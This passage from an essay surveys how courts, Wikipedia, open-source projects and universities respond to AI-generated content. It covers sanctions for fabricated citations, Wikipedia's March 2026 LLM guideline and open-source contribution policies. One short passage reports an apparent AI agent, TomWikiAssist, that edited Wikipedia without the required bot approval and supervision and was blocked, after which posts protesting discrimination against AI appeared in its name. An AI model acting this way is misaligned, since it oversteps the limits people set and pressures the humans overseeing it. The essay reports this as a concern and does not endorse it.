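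A smaller share of cases also now leads to penalties. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 524 American cases for 2025, with 97 monetary sanctions and 59 referrals to disciplinary bodies. For 2026, up to late July, she counted 668 cases, with 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. Monetary sanctions fell from about 19 per cent of cases to about 9 per cent. Some of the newer cases may still end in a fine, and the totals include people without lawyers, whom judges tend to treat more gently.

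Judges usually impose the harshest sanctions on lawyers who conceal what happened. In *Fletcher*, the court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI until the court asked. The court fined her $2,500 and said that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases with sanctions and found that many judges similarly advised lawyers to be forthcoming. Lighter sanctions for honesty encourage lawyers to correct errors early, but they also reduce the penalty for not checking in the first place.

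### Certificates and the general duty

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided *Fletcher*. It had earlier drafted a rule requiring anyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output for accuracy. The court received 13 comments, and many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. It dropped the draft and posted a reminder on its website instead. In *Fletcher*, it held that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases.

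As part of a sanction in June, the Ninth Circuit required a firm to provide a certificate for two years. Other bodies want to spell out the general duty without asking about AI. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas has proposed requiring whoever signs a filing to vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

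A certificate reminds lawyers of the duty just before they file, and makes it harder for them to plead ignorance afterwards. But LoDuca had declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true without opening the cases. Questions about AI use are also becoming harder to answer, because ordinary research services now contain AI. The lawyer in *Fletcher* listed two AI products among what she called free online case repositories. The Texas and California proposals avoid this difficulty. Shay Elbaum's suggestion, reported in Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026), would go further by making people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite, so they would have to find the cases first.

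### Why lawyers still don't check

People who represent themselves have no licence to lose and never learned the profession's habits. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. Their filings are therefore weak evidence of whether the professional norm works. The several hundred American lawyers in the database are harder to explain, since they knew the duty and risked their reputations.

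Time pressure must explain some failures to check citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware lawyer who received a brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors. But checking whether a case exists takes very little time, and the non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool for it. Schwartz had an extra month to write his filing, and weeks more after Avianca's lawyers challenged it. Lack of time better explains why lawyers fail to read the real cases they cite. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which take longer to verify.

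Misplaced trust better explains *Mata*. Schwartz said the fake decisions had convincing captions, judges and facts, although Castel did not believe Schwartz was fooled for as long as he claimed. Three years of publicity have made general ignorance a poor excuse, but lawyers may now place the same trust in products made for them. In *United States v. Farris*, decided by the Sixth Circuit in April 2026, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the publisher of Westlaw. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

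Better tools may even weaken the incentive to check, because it is easy to stop checking when you rarely find an error. If a tool invents one citation in a hundred, a lawyer who checks briefs with 20 citations each will find no invented case in about four briefs out of five (0.99 to the power of 20 is 0.82).

The third possibility is that many lawyers never had the habit of checking whether a case exists, because they didn't need it. A lawyer who found a decision in a law report or a database knew that it was real. LLMs can cite cases that don't exist, so lawyers now have to add a step that their training may never have made automatic. In his review, LoDuca followed an older habit of trusting a colleague of more than 25 years and reading for flow and grammar.

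The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from lawyers who knew the risk. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes the chair of a law firm's AI subcommittee, who filed quotations that did not exist. His firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When told of the error, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. A court fined him $2,500. He almost certainly knew that AI makes mistakes, yet even after the warning he did not check his argument against the decisions. Cases like his cannot show how common the failure is, because lawyers who check their citations don't end up in the database.

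If much of the problem is a missing habit, a check that firms build into every filing should help more than another warning. Software can already do part of this check by flagging citations that match no known case. But as Hicks points out, it cannot determine whether a real case supports the argument, so somebody still has to read the case.

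## Wikipedia's rule on AI-written articles

Volunteers, many of them using pseudonyms, write and check Wikipedia's articles. Nobody is paid to look for mistakes, whereas a lawyer who cites an invented case usually faces an opponent who is. On 20 March 2026 the editors of the English-language edition adopted a rule against using LLMs to generate or rewrite article text.

### How volunteers make a rule

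The Wikimedia Foundation, a charity, runs Wikipedia's website, but the editors of each language edition write most of the rules about what articles may contain. On the English edition, an editor who wants a major new rule posts a proposal on a public page, and other editors say whether they support it and why, often over about a month. An experienced editor who took no part then judges whether the discussion reached a consensus, and if it did not, the old rule stands. This editor weighs the arguments as well as the number of votes, so a good objection based on existing policy can outweigh several votes given without reasons.

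Wikipedia's LLM rule is a guideline, though news reports often call it a policy. Guidelines are slightly weaker than policies: editors should generally follow them, but exceptions are allowed. A long-standing policy also lets editors ignore any rule that prevents them from improving the encyclopedia.

### From two sentences to a ban

Wikipedia editors began experimenting with ChatGPT within days of its release. In December 2022 one editor used it to draft an article about the titles of artworks. Another asked it about "weaponized incompetence" and got a decent overview with invented citations. Editors started drafting a policy in 2023, but the community then considered a ban too harsh because LLMs saved people work.

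The drafts that followed kept failing. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports that editors agreed on the need for change but found the proposals either too vague or too rigid. If a rule only required editors to use LLMs with care, they would have to argue over every case. People who use an LLM to correct their punctuation would vote against a rule that banned all LLM use.

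In November 2025 the editors settled for a much smaller guideline of two sentences, which Willison (2025) quoted a few days after its adoption. It said that LLMs were useful tools but not good at creating entirely new articles, and that editors should not use them to generate new articles "from scratch". The one-line summary at the top of the page was "Don't do it." But an editor could have an LLM rewrite every paragraph of an existing article, or add five sections to a very short one, without breaking the rule. According to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026), many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

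A proposal to replace it with something more substantial also failed. But the closer found "consensus for better guidelines" in the spirit of the draft, according to the closing judgement quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. A vote count would have shown only that the proposal failed, whereas this finding gave the next proposer good reason to try again.

The proposer was Ellia Lebleu, a doctoral student in AI in Rennes who edits as Chaotic Enby. In 2023 Lebleu co-founded WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that finds and removes faulty LLM text. The group helped write the new draft. Lebleu told 404 Media that the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry" as complaints about LLMs took up more and more of administrators' time.

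AI agents, which can edit on their own, added to the worry. In early March an account called TomWikiAssist, apparently an agent, created several articles and edited others. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can run day and night, and so can cause far more disruption than a person using an LLM. Wikipedia has required approval and human supervision for bots since 2002, and TomWikiAssist had no approval. InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026) reports that Wikipedia blocked the account, and that posts complaining of discrimination against AI then appeared in the agent's name.

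The new guideline passed with about 95 per cent of participants in favour. 404 Media reported the vote as 40 to 2, and Vucense, a smaller technology site, reported it as 44 to 2. Hannah Clover, a prominent editor, told Adair that LLM text had been "really frowned upon for a while", so for regular editors the vote mostly formalised a norm they already held.

### What the rule allows

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now covers existing articles as well as new ones, and has two exceptions.

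The first is for copyediting. Editors may ask an LLM to suggest refinements to their own writing and may adopt some after reviewing them, provided the LLM adds no content of its own. The guideline warns that an LLM can go further than the editor asked and change the meaning. For example, if a source reports that a mayor attended the opening of a bridge, an LLM smoothing the editor's sentence might write that the mayor "led" the opening, which the source doesn't support.

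The second exception is for translating articles from other language editions. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation is correct, remove anything the LLM invented and check the sources of the original. These conditions address a problem 404 Media had reported earlier, when some editors' LLM translations introduced errors into articles.

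Surprisingly for a ban on machine-written text, the translation exception allows an LLM to produce every English sentence in an article. The exception is consistent with the rest of the rule because the translator can compare the English with the original, whose claims people have usually already matched to sources.

The guideline also lets editors use an LLM for research, such as looking for sources or gaps in an article. Separate rules prohibit AI-generated images and the use of generative AI in discussions between editors, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), by LiAnna Davis of Wiki Education, a charity that helps university classes write for Wikipedia.

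### The policies behind it

The guideline's stated reason for the ban is that LLM text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. Of these three policies, verifiability requires that readers be able to check each claim against a reliable published source. The policy against original research excludes conclusions that no such source has drawn. Neutrality requires articles to represent the sources fairly and without promotion.

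LLM text often fails on verifiability in ways that are hard to see. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the clean-up work, describes an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its LLM-written passages cited real but off-topic German and French sources, and the French one was about a different creature. An editor who only checked that the sources existed would have found nothing wrong. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) summarises a panel discussion in which Sage Ross, the charity's chief technology officer, said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a specific claim to a specific source.

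Oliver Wunsch, an art historian on the same panel, said that when a detector flagged his students' text, he could always find some way it failed the verifiability standard. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was describing only flagged text. Someone who looked as hard at students' own writing would probably find bad citations there too.

Davis acknowledges that AI use was not necessarily a problem for Wiki Education as long as the content was accurate. Wikipedia could therefore have held editors responsible for the accuracy of what they post, as the American Bar Association did for lawyers. But a lawyer can lose a reputation and a licence, while a Wikipedia editor may be an anonymous account that its owner abandons the next day. Checking also takes much longer than writing, since an LLM can produce a page with twenty plausible citations in under a minute, and a volunteer then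 has to find and read twenty sources. In the 2025 debate over faster deletion, one volunteer who reviews new drafts complained of a non-stop flood of terrible ones. Because volunteers have so little time for checking, a ban makes sense even if it excludes some good text.

Some editors support the rule for another reason. Barkeep49, who wrote an early essay on the challenge of AI, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that humans write the content. This reason would still apply if an LLM cited its sources perfectly, but the guideline's own reason would not. For now, both reasons support the rule. In *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, Kitson (2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in June that newer models invent less but that the problem remains "very, very bad".

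### People who write like an LLM

Editors used to judge a newcomer partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. Ross said that LLMs make those signals less reliable. LLMs also help people who want to promote a company or a cause by making it easier to imitate Wikipedia's neutral tone, which used to take some effort.

Editors have therefore collected other signs of AI writing. Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with Lebleu in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describes how these signs have changed. In 2023 and early 2024, editors could recognize ChatGPT's writing by stock phrases such as "stands as a testament" and by sections explaining why the subject was important. By 2025 the signs were more structural, such as too many lists of three, and they were evidence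 of AI writing only when several occurred together.

Signs of AI writing can never be conclusive, because LLMs learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's editors. Wikipedia's advice page on these signs describes them as potential signs of a problem, not the problem itself. The guideline acknowledges that some editors naturally write like an LLM, and it requires more than style or language to justify sanctions. Automatic detectors also make mistakes, and even when they correctly flag AI text, someone other than the suspected editor may have added it. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at Notre Dame, traced some of the flags on her students' work to AI text that was already in the articles they were editing.

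Better evidence comes from checking what an editor did and the sources they cited. Le Fil IA gives the example of five articles of several thousand words each in five minutes, which is suspicious however the articles read. The clean-up group's guide, as 林 describes it, recommends checking whether citations support the text and then looking at the same person's other recent additions. Software can show who first added a passage. The guide also suggests talking to the editor, and asking rather than accusing when there is doubt.

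### Removing the text

Volunteers rarely need to prove that an LLM wrote a sentence before removing it. If the cited source does not support the sentence, they can delete it under the verifiability policy. Proof of LLM use matters more when they want to sanction an editor or delete a whole page quickly.

Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 the English edition added a faster route, known as G15, for LLM-generated pages that no human has reviewed. An editor nominates the page and an administrator decides. The evidence has to be something that a person who read the page would probably have removed:

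- a leftover reply from the chatbot, such as an offer to rewrite the text;
- odd technical markup that a chatbot left behind;
- references that do not exist or make no sense.

According to 林, editors must first rule out innocent explanations such as a typing error or a dead link, and neither one bad reference nor a high score from a detector is enough on its own. The page's creator can contest the nomination by pressing a button on the page and giving reasons. After a deletion, they can appeal to the administrator or ask for a formal review.

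G15 is therefore narrower than the March guideline. Someone who has an LLM write an article, then checks every citation and tidies the prose, has broken the guideline, but the article will show none of the signs G15 covers. As with ICML's hidden text, enforcement mostly catches careless people. This matters less on Wikipedia than at ICML, where reviewers had promised other people their own judgement. An undetected article whose citations are all sound does little harm to readers, although it would still disappoint Barkeep49.

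### The German edition

The German-language Wikipedia acted a month earlier, in February 2026, when almost two-thirds of voters supported what heise online calls a comprehensive ban. The ban expressly forbids articles generated with LLMs. Heise online lists exceptions for translation, error detection and research. The exception for error detection is narrower than the English Wikipedia's exception for copyediting, which also lets editors adopt the LLM's wording.

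The German rule also had far more opposition. More than a third of participants did not support it, compared with about one in twenty on the English edition. The English editors may have agreed more readily because their proposal came after several failures and left more room for everyday use. David Lovett, a veteran English editor who writes about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the English rule but did not think it was strict enough.

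Lebleu credited the German edition and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with setting a precedent, and predicted a "domino effect" on other platforms. Baronchelli described how journals and universities had copied one another in a similar way, but not every platform has followed, nor has every edition of Wikipedia. In October the Chinese-language edition had two clean-up projects for machine-generated text, one a placeholder page and the other still in preparation.

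### Since March

Both English exceptions were still in place in October 2026, and much of the clean-up work was still manual. One volunteer has built an AI tool that checks whether citations support the claims, but Lebleu said it also makes mistakes. Editors have long used machine learning to catch vandalism, so few object to AI that helps with checking.

The English edition has also added two automatic filters. One has looked for possible AI text since December 2025. The other has run since 16 September 2026 and looks for citations that may come from an AI system. The newer filter suggests that LLM text kept arriving after the ban, but it doesn't show whether the amount rose or fell.

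One likely reason is that many people who paste in LLM text have never heard of the rule. Fewer than fifty editors voted on it, and someone writing a first article has probably not read the guidelines. The rule may be a norm in Bicchieri's sense among regular editors, but it can hardly be one for newcomers who do not know about it.

Since 24 September, the English edition's visual editor has by default shown a warning that draws attention to the rule when someone pastes in a long enough passage carrying hidden information that identifies ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or DeepSeek as its source. The person can remove the text or keep it, but must give a reason for keeping it. The warning does not appear if the text has lost the hidden information before it is pasted.

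## Open-source software projects and AI-written contributions

Most open-source software projects review contributions before accepting them, so every piece of LLM-written code adds to what reviewers have to read. Wikipedia, by contrast, publishes edits immediately and leaves volunteers to remove bad ones later.

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on under a licence. A small group of maintainers, many of them volunteers, looks after each project. An outsider who wants to fix a fault copies the code, changes it and sends the change back, often as a "pull request" on the website GitHub. A maintainer reads the change, asks questions and either merges it into the project or turns it down. Outsiders can also open "issues" to report faults or make requests.

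Outsiders used to have to understand the code, write a change and test it before submitting it, which discouraged people who weren't serious. An LLM can now do all of this in minutes. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) quotes GitHub's summary from February: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not."

### LLVM and the extractive contribution

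LLVM is a set of tools for building compilers, which turn human-written code into instructions a computer can run. Its developers had always received some nuisance contributions and had managed without a formal rule against them. They adopted one after LLM-assisted nuisance contributions increased during 2025, as they explained in *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*.

LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything an LLM wrote for them before they ask anyone else to look at it. They count as its author and should be able to answer questions about it. They must also label work that contains a substantial amount of machine-generated material, for instance with a line that begins "Assisted-by". The label is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of the software a machine wrote.

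LLVM bans AI agents from acting in its online spaces without a person's approval, and review tools from posting comments that nobody has checked. It also forbids using AI on issues marked "good first issue". Few of these are urgent, and maintainers offer them to newcomers to help them learn the code.

The policy is based on an idea from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A contribution is "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more work than it is worth to the project. LLMs make such contributions more common, as this hypothetical example helps explain. Suppose a newcomer takes 180 minutes to write a small fix by hand, and a maintainer who could have written it in 30 minutes takes 40 to review it. The project loses 10 minutes of the maintainer's time. But if one newcomer in twenty stays and eventually does 100 hours of maintenance, each newcomer contributes five hours on average,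 and the review is well worth the time. LLVM's maintainers used to review almost anything for this reason.

Now suppose the newcomer gets the fix from an LLM in 5 minutes, doesn't read it, and passes the maintainer's questions back to the LLM. The project loses the same 10 minutes, and the newcomer learns nothing that would help them become a maintainer. In the 180 minutes that one fix used to take, they could send 36 fixes, which would take 24 hours to review. If they instead spent half an hour checking and shortening the LLM's fix, so that reviewing it took only 20 minutes, the project would gain 10 minutes.

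A maintainer who thinks a contribution breaks the policy pastes in a prewritten reply asking the contributor to justify it. If the contributor doesn't make the contribution smaller or more useful, moderators can lock the conversation. LLVM acknowledges that nobody can judge these qualities objectively and leaves the decision to its maintainers. Like ICLR, it mostly applies a standard, although its ban on using AI for beginners' tasks is a fixed rule.

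### Why curl stopped paying for bug reports

The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, changed people's incentives instead. In April 2019 they began a "bug bounty", paying people who reported security faults. Chiang reports that it led to 87 confirmed faults and more than $100,000 in payments. In earlier years more than 15 per cent of the reports were real, but from 2025 fewer than 5 per cent were, so the developers had to read more than twenty reports, on average, to find a real fault.

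The curl project ended its bounty for fault reports on 31 January 2026 to remove the reward for inventing them. Curl's author blamed a sharp rise in "AI slop", a common term for poor machine-generated material produced in bulk, though other reports had also become worse. People can still report faults, but honest researchers are no longer paid for doing so.

Pull requests have not caused curl the same trouble, because maintainers don't look at one until it has passed all 200 automated tests. In Lessig's terms, curl used the market against bad reports and already had a design that stopped bad code. Design works better where it is available, because it doesn't penalise good contributors. But a report of a security hole is harder to test automatically than a code change.

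GitHub has given other projects similar controls. Since June 2026, maintainers have been able to limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once and restrict opening issues to approved collaborators. Chiang worries about restricting issues, because they are the main way people who don't write code report problems. Chiang also warns against mistaking these limits for protection from attackers, who have often planted malicious code through accounts that a project already trusted.

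### The Linux kernel and its disappearing tag

In late 2025 the maintainers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, agreed that a person must be responsible for every patch (a proposed change), that purely machine-generated patches were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that written guidance followed with Linux 7.0. Everyone who submits a patch adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute it. The guidance forbade AI agents to add this line and told people who had used AI to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the tool and version.

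An earlier Linux kernel patch showed why reviewers might want to know whether an LLM wrote the code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*, the kernel maintainer Sasha Levin submitted a patch without disclosing that an LLM had written all of it, including the description. The code worked but slowed the kernel, and reviewers missed this. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, admitted that they had not reviewed the patch properly, partly because it was not labeled as AI-written.

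Torvalds (2026) nevertheless objected to special rules for AI. In a January message to the kernel's mailing list, he argued that people who send slop will never label it, so documentation can only guide those who act in good faith. He wanted the documentation to treat AI as "just a tool" and to take no side on whether AI was a disaster or a revolution. He is surely right that a written rule won't stop people who ignore it, but LLVM's policy still gives tired maintainers an agreed reason to turn a contribution down.

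The tag was a requirement for only a few months. On 1 July Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming products gave their makers free advertising. The next day Jeff Layton proposed deleting it. In the message that Pinchart (2026) answered, Layton argued that not everyone used the tag, though many people tried to in good faith, and that it was unclear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that he already found the tag useful, because he wanted to review LLM-assisted patches with that in mind. He wrote that if people lied when he asked, "that's on them".

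In October the maintainers agreed to drop the tag. The Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), reported that they still want to know how a contributor made a patch. They suggested putting this in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the permanent record of changes. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstated the change by making it sound like the end of disclosure.

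Reviewers therefore still get the information when they need it, but people who later study the code may not find it. LPAR, a critical blog, objects that nobody will be able to tell whether LLMs caused a decline in the kernel's quality. It also argues that Linux's licence will become unenforceable in the United States, where purely machine-generated material gets no copyright. The licence obliges companies that distribute modified versions to share their code. The first objection is sound, but the second goes too far because people wrote decades of kernel code before LLMs existed. The licence argument could still apply to newer parts of the kernel.

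### The case for a ban

Other projects refuse AI-written contributions altogether. Servo, which makes software for displaying web pages, accepts no LLM-generated content, according to Open Source Says No (2026), a website that tracks such policies. The video downloader yt-dlp forbids AI for any kind of contribution. The maintainers of stb, a set of programming libraries, even refuse code that a person wrote and an AI reviewed. Meilisearch, a search engine with AI features of its own, bans AI-generated content only in contributions from outsiders, which suggests that its developers worry mainly about who is using AI.

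RedMonk's *The Generative AI Policy Landscape in Open Source* (2026), which compares about 70 organisations, groups the concerns behind their policies under quality, copyright and ethics. Matthias Geiger set out all of them, and added one about newcomers, in a proposal to ban LLM contributions to Debian. Debian is a free operating system that volunteers assemble from thousands of separate programs. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) includes his reasons:

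- Debian requires clear copyright and licensing for everything it distributes, and the legal status of LLM output is unclear.
- LLMs make mistakes. Debian's methods for packaging software have changed over the years, and an LLM tends to mix old and new ones in ways that a beginner could not correct.
- Newcomers who depend on LLMs strain reviewers without learning the work, so they cannot replace developers who burn out.
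- AI companies copy the web without regard for licences and use enormous resources. Their automated visits had made parts of Debian's own website unreachable.

Supporters of AI use mostly reply that contributors are already responsible for what they submit. This is a good answer on quality but a weaker one on copyright, because a person can test whether code works but can't easily tell whether an LLM has reproduced somebody else's. According to Tom's Hardware, the software company Red Hat has warned that contributors who use LLMs cannot really guarantee where their code came from, although they are asked to certify their right to submit it when they add the kernel's sign-off line. The developers of NetBSD, another free operating system, banned LLM output because they considered it legally "tainted".

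Holding contributors responsible for their code does not address the ethical objection, since good code can come from a company whose methods a volunteer opposes. But Geiger's proposed ban on contributions would not have kept such code out of Debian, because it exempted the "upstream" projects whose programs Debian packages, including the Linux kernel.

The scope of a ban is also hard to define. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2026), the kernel developer Ted Ts'o pointed out that maintainers were using machine learning by 2018 to choose which fixes to copy into older kernel versions. Anyone who rejected all code built with AI assistance would have to go back to a kernel from several Debian versions ago.

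### Debian votes

In August 2026 Debian's developers ranked eight proposals and "none of the above", and the count compared each option with every other. Of 1,045 developers, 425 voted, according to Debian's *vote 002 results* (2026).

Geiger's ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed Debian's Social Contract, the project's statement of principles. It did not even get a simple majority, because 144 voters preferred it to "none of the above" and 257 did not. The winner, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat it by 287 to 115.

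Under the winning text, Debian neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit. They may not give confidential material, such as details of undisclosed security faults, to outside AI services without explicit permission. They should discuss large automated changes beforehand, and a person must oversee these changes. Debian encourages contributors to disclose AI use but does not require it. The winning text beat, by 203 to 148, a proposal that asked people to disclose significant AI use. In *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, Pogorelec (2026) observes that the resolution relies on human review but adds no new check.

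Opinion was more divided than the result suggests. Another proposal, "Debian is created by humans", would have let contributors use AI for research and criticism but kept its output out of their contributions. Its supporters argued that people who use AI often leave others to deal with the problems it causes. Developers preferred it to "none of the above" by 213 votes to 192, so a narrow majority found it acceptable.

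In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, written during the vote, Hertzog (2026) said he would make LLMs disappear if he had a magic wand, but he also wanted to avoid dividing the project or putting off newcomers. He was glad that the ballot was secret, and had twice hesitated to publish his views for fear of alienating friends. Such hesitation can lead members to misperceive the group's norm. A secret ballot with published totals corrects this without revealing how anyone voted.

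It's FOSS reports that Antoine Le Gonidec, who had supported Geiger's proposal, left Debian after the vote because he considered the project's neutrality a form of collaboration. Developers who leave an open-source project can also copy its code and start a rival project, called a "fork". The lead developer of GZDoom, a program for playing and modifying the game *Doom*, used AI-generated patches without disclosing it and told his critics to fork the project if they objected. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the contributors did so.

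### What most projects require

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined the 1,000 most popular active projects on GitHub, ranked by the "stars" users give them. They searched the projects' guidelines for terms such as "LLM", checked the results by hand and found 118 projects with a policy on AI use by contributors.

| What the policy does | Policies | Share of 118 |
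|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI-assisted contributions | 60 | 51% |
| Permits them without encouraging them | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids them | 26 | 22% |
| Requires disclosure | 60 | 51% |
| Requires a human in the loop | 88 | 74% |

78 per cent of the policies allow help from AI, and many more require a person to take responsibility for the contribution than require disclosure. The disclosure figure is probably a little too high, because Hora and Robbes counted Electron, which only encourages disclosure. Four projects, including the database ClickHouse, which compares AI to a keyboard, explicitly state that contributors need not disclose their use of AI.

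Hora and Robbes complain that many policies require disclosure of "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful" use without defining these words. This leaves an honest contributor unsure whether a few AI-suggested lines count. The survey covers only popular projects and found no policy in nearly nine out of ten of them. Contributors to projects without a policy have to work out what is acceptable from earlier discussions or a maintainer's reaction.

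The 22 per cent includes projects that only discourage AI, so outright bans are rarer. Chiang reports that Open Source Says No listed 221 projects on 20 November 2026, of which 24, or about 11 per cent, banned AI-generated contributions. The site accepts only projects with 5,000 or more GitHub stars and major infrastructure such as programming languages and operating systems. By 2 December it listed 30 bans, up from 22 on 11 November. Some of that increase may come from older bans, because visitors can suggest projects for the list.

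### The ban on r/opensource

A ban can also cover the promotion of software. On 24 October 2026 the moderators of r/opensource, a Reddit forum where developers show their work, stopped accepting posts about software that uses AI, was written by AI or is meant for use with AI. *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a project must also be at least a year old and have an existing community and roughly three or more contributors. The moderators permanently ban anyone who tries to post and then asks them for an exception, a rule they linked to an estimated 20 such messages a day.

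The extra conditions exclude many people who don't use AI. One developer had maintained a program without AI for nine years, and it had more than 300 stars on GitHub, but it no longer qualified because nobody else had contributed to it. A project's age and number of contributors are quick to check, and checking them does exclude projects generated over a weekend, but they are poor evidence of whether someone used AI.

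The moderators told people who don't speak English to find another community, because they could not distinguish AI-written posts from AI-translated ones. Another moderator, who had learned of the changes only from automatic notifications, publicly disagreed with this rule. Wikipedia's editors faced the same difficulty and allowed LLM translation if the translator could check it. A forum moderator has no time to find out whether a poster can check a translation, but a post in clumsy English, or one with the original text beside the translation, would do readers little harm.

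The ban comes close to a taboo, since it covers far more than the many careless projects that prompted it. More than a dozen commenters asked whether it now excluded the Linux kernel, because Torvalds uses AI in his work on it. The moderator who announced the rules conceded that there was no objective way to apply them. *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the moderators promised to revisit the rules after the backlash, but had not resolved the matter by 27 October.

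### Have better models weakened the quality argument?

In a July message that Willison (2026) quoted, Torvalds wrote that AI was now "clearly" a useful tool, though this might not have been clear even a year earlier. He told developers who could not accept this to fork Linux or walk away. Pogorelec cites a 2025 analysis by the security company OX Security of more than 300 code repositories, 50 of them from teams that used AI coding tools. It found that the AI-written code was no worse per line than the rest, and that the problems came from its volume. Models have improved since then.

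The claim that LLMs write bad code is therefore much weaker than it was. But the quality of the code maintainers receive depends on how carefully contributors check it before deciding to submit it. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance assumes that an AI able to find a bug can almost always fix it too, but says maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. It therefore requires the AI to try to build a "reproducer", which triggers the bug on demand, for any bug that isn't trivial. Maintainers can run a reproducer far faster than they can evaluate a written argument.

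Better models do less to solve the problem of volume. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project receives 100 pull requests a month and 20 are good. If models improve until half are good, but requests rise to 1,000 a month, the maintainers have to read 500 good changes instead of 20, and 500 bad ones instead of 80. They would need to review faster, and AI may help with that too. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the kernel project has begun using Meta's AI for code reviews.

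A good enough model also makes some outside contributions unnecessary. If a maintainer can get the same fix from the same model, a stranger's pull request saves very little work, and the stranger helps more by reporting a bug the maintainer didn't know about.

The arguments from copyright and ethics do not depend on how well LLMs write code, but the argument about newcomers gets stronger as LLMs improve, because a beginner who no longer has to learn enough to repair a model's mistakes may never need to speak to a maintainer. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at a Python conference. The organisers expected to hear about review time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of contact with people they used to teach. One had suspected a contributor of being an AI agent, pressed the point, and learned that the contributor was a person.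 Fifteen people at one event can't represent all maintainers, but measures of code quality would miss the loss they described.

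## Students: declarations, shame and study habits

The maintainers at the Python conference missed teaching newcomers, but a software project can still use a good fix whose author learned nothing from making it. A teacher who assigns an essay on the causes of the First World War has no such use for the essay itself, and sets it to help students get better at weighing sources and building an argument. A correct answer that improves neither skill defeats the purpose.

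The same act can therefore be good use of AI in one course and bad use in another. An economics student who asks an LLM to fix the code that draws their graphs loses very little, because the lecturer wants to teach economics. A student in an introductory programming course who makes the same request has skipped the exercise. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a student who hands mental work to AI may be freer to explore ideas but may also avoid the effort that would have taught them something. Saravi (2026), in *AI shaming is not AI literacy*, argues that teachers should ask what a student used the tool for and whether they can explain the result, because teachers learn very little from knowing only whether the student used AI.

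Holding people responsible for accuracy, as the American Bar Association does, doesn't work for students, because a student who checks every citation in an LLM's draft may have learned only how to check citations. Teachers can rarely tell from the finished essay which parts the student worked out, so many universities ask students to declare how they used AI.

### The declaration on the coversheet

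King's Business School in London added a mandatory declaration of AI use to its coursework coversheet. Chahna Gonsalves, who teaches marketing there, studied how students responded. *Structuring Transparency* (Micallef and Petrovska, 2026) reports that 74 per cent of students did not complete the declaration. The reasons students gave Gonsalves in interviews were fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement by staff, and the example of other students. Some felt that filling in the form was like admitting to plagiarism.

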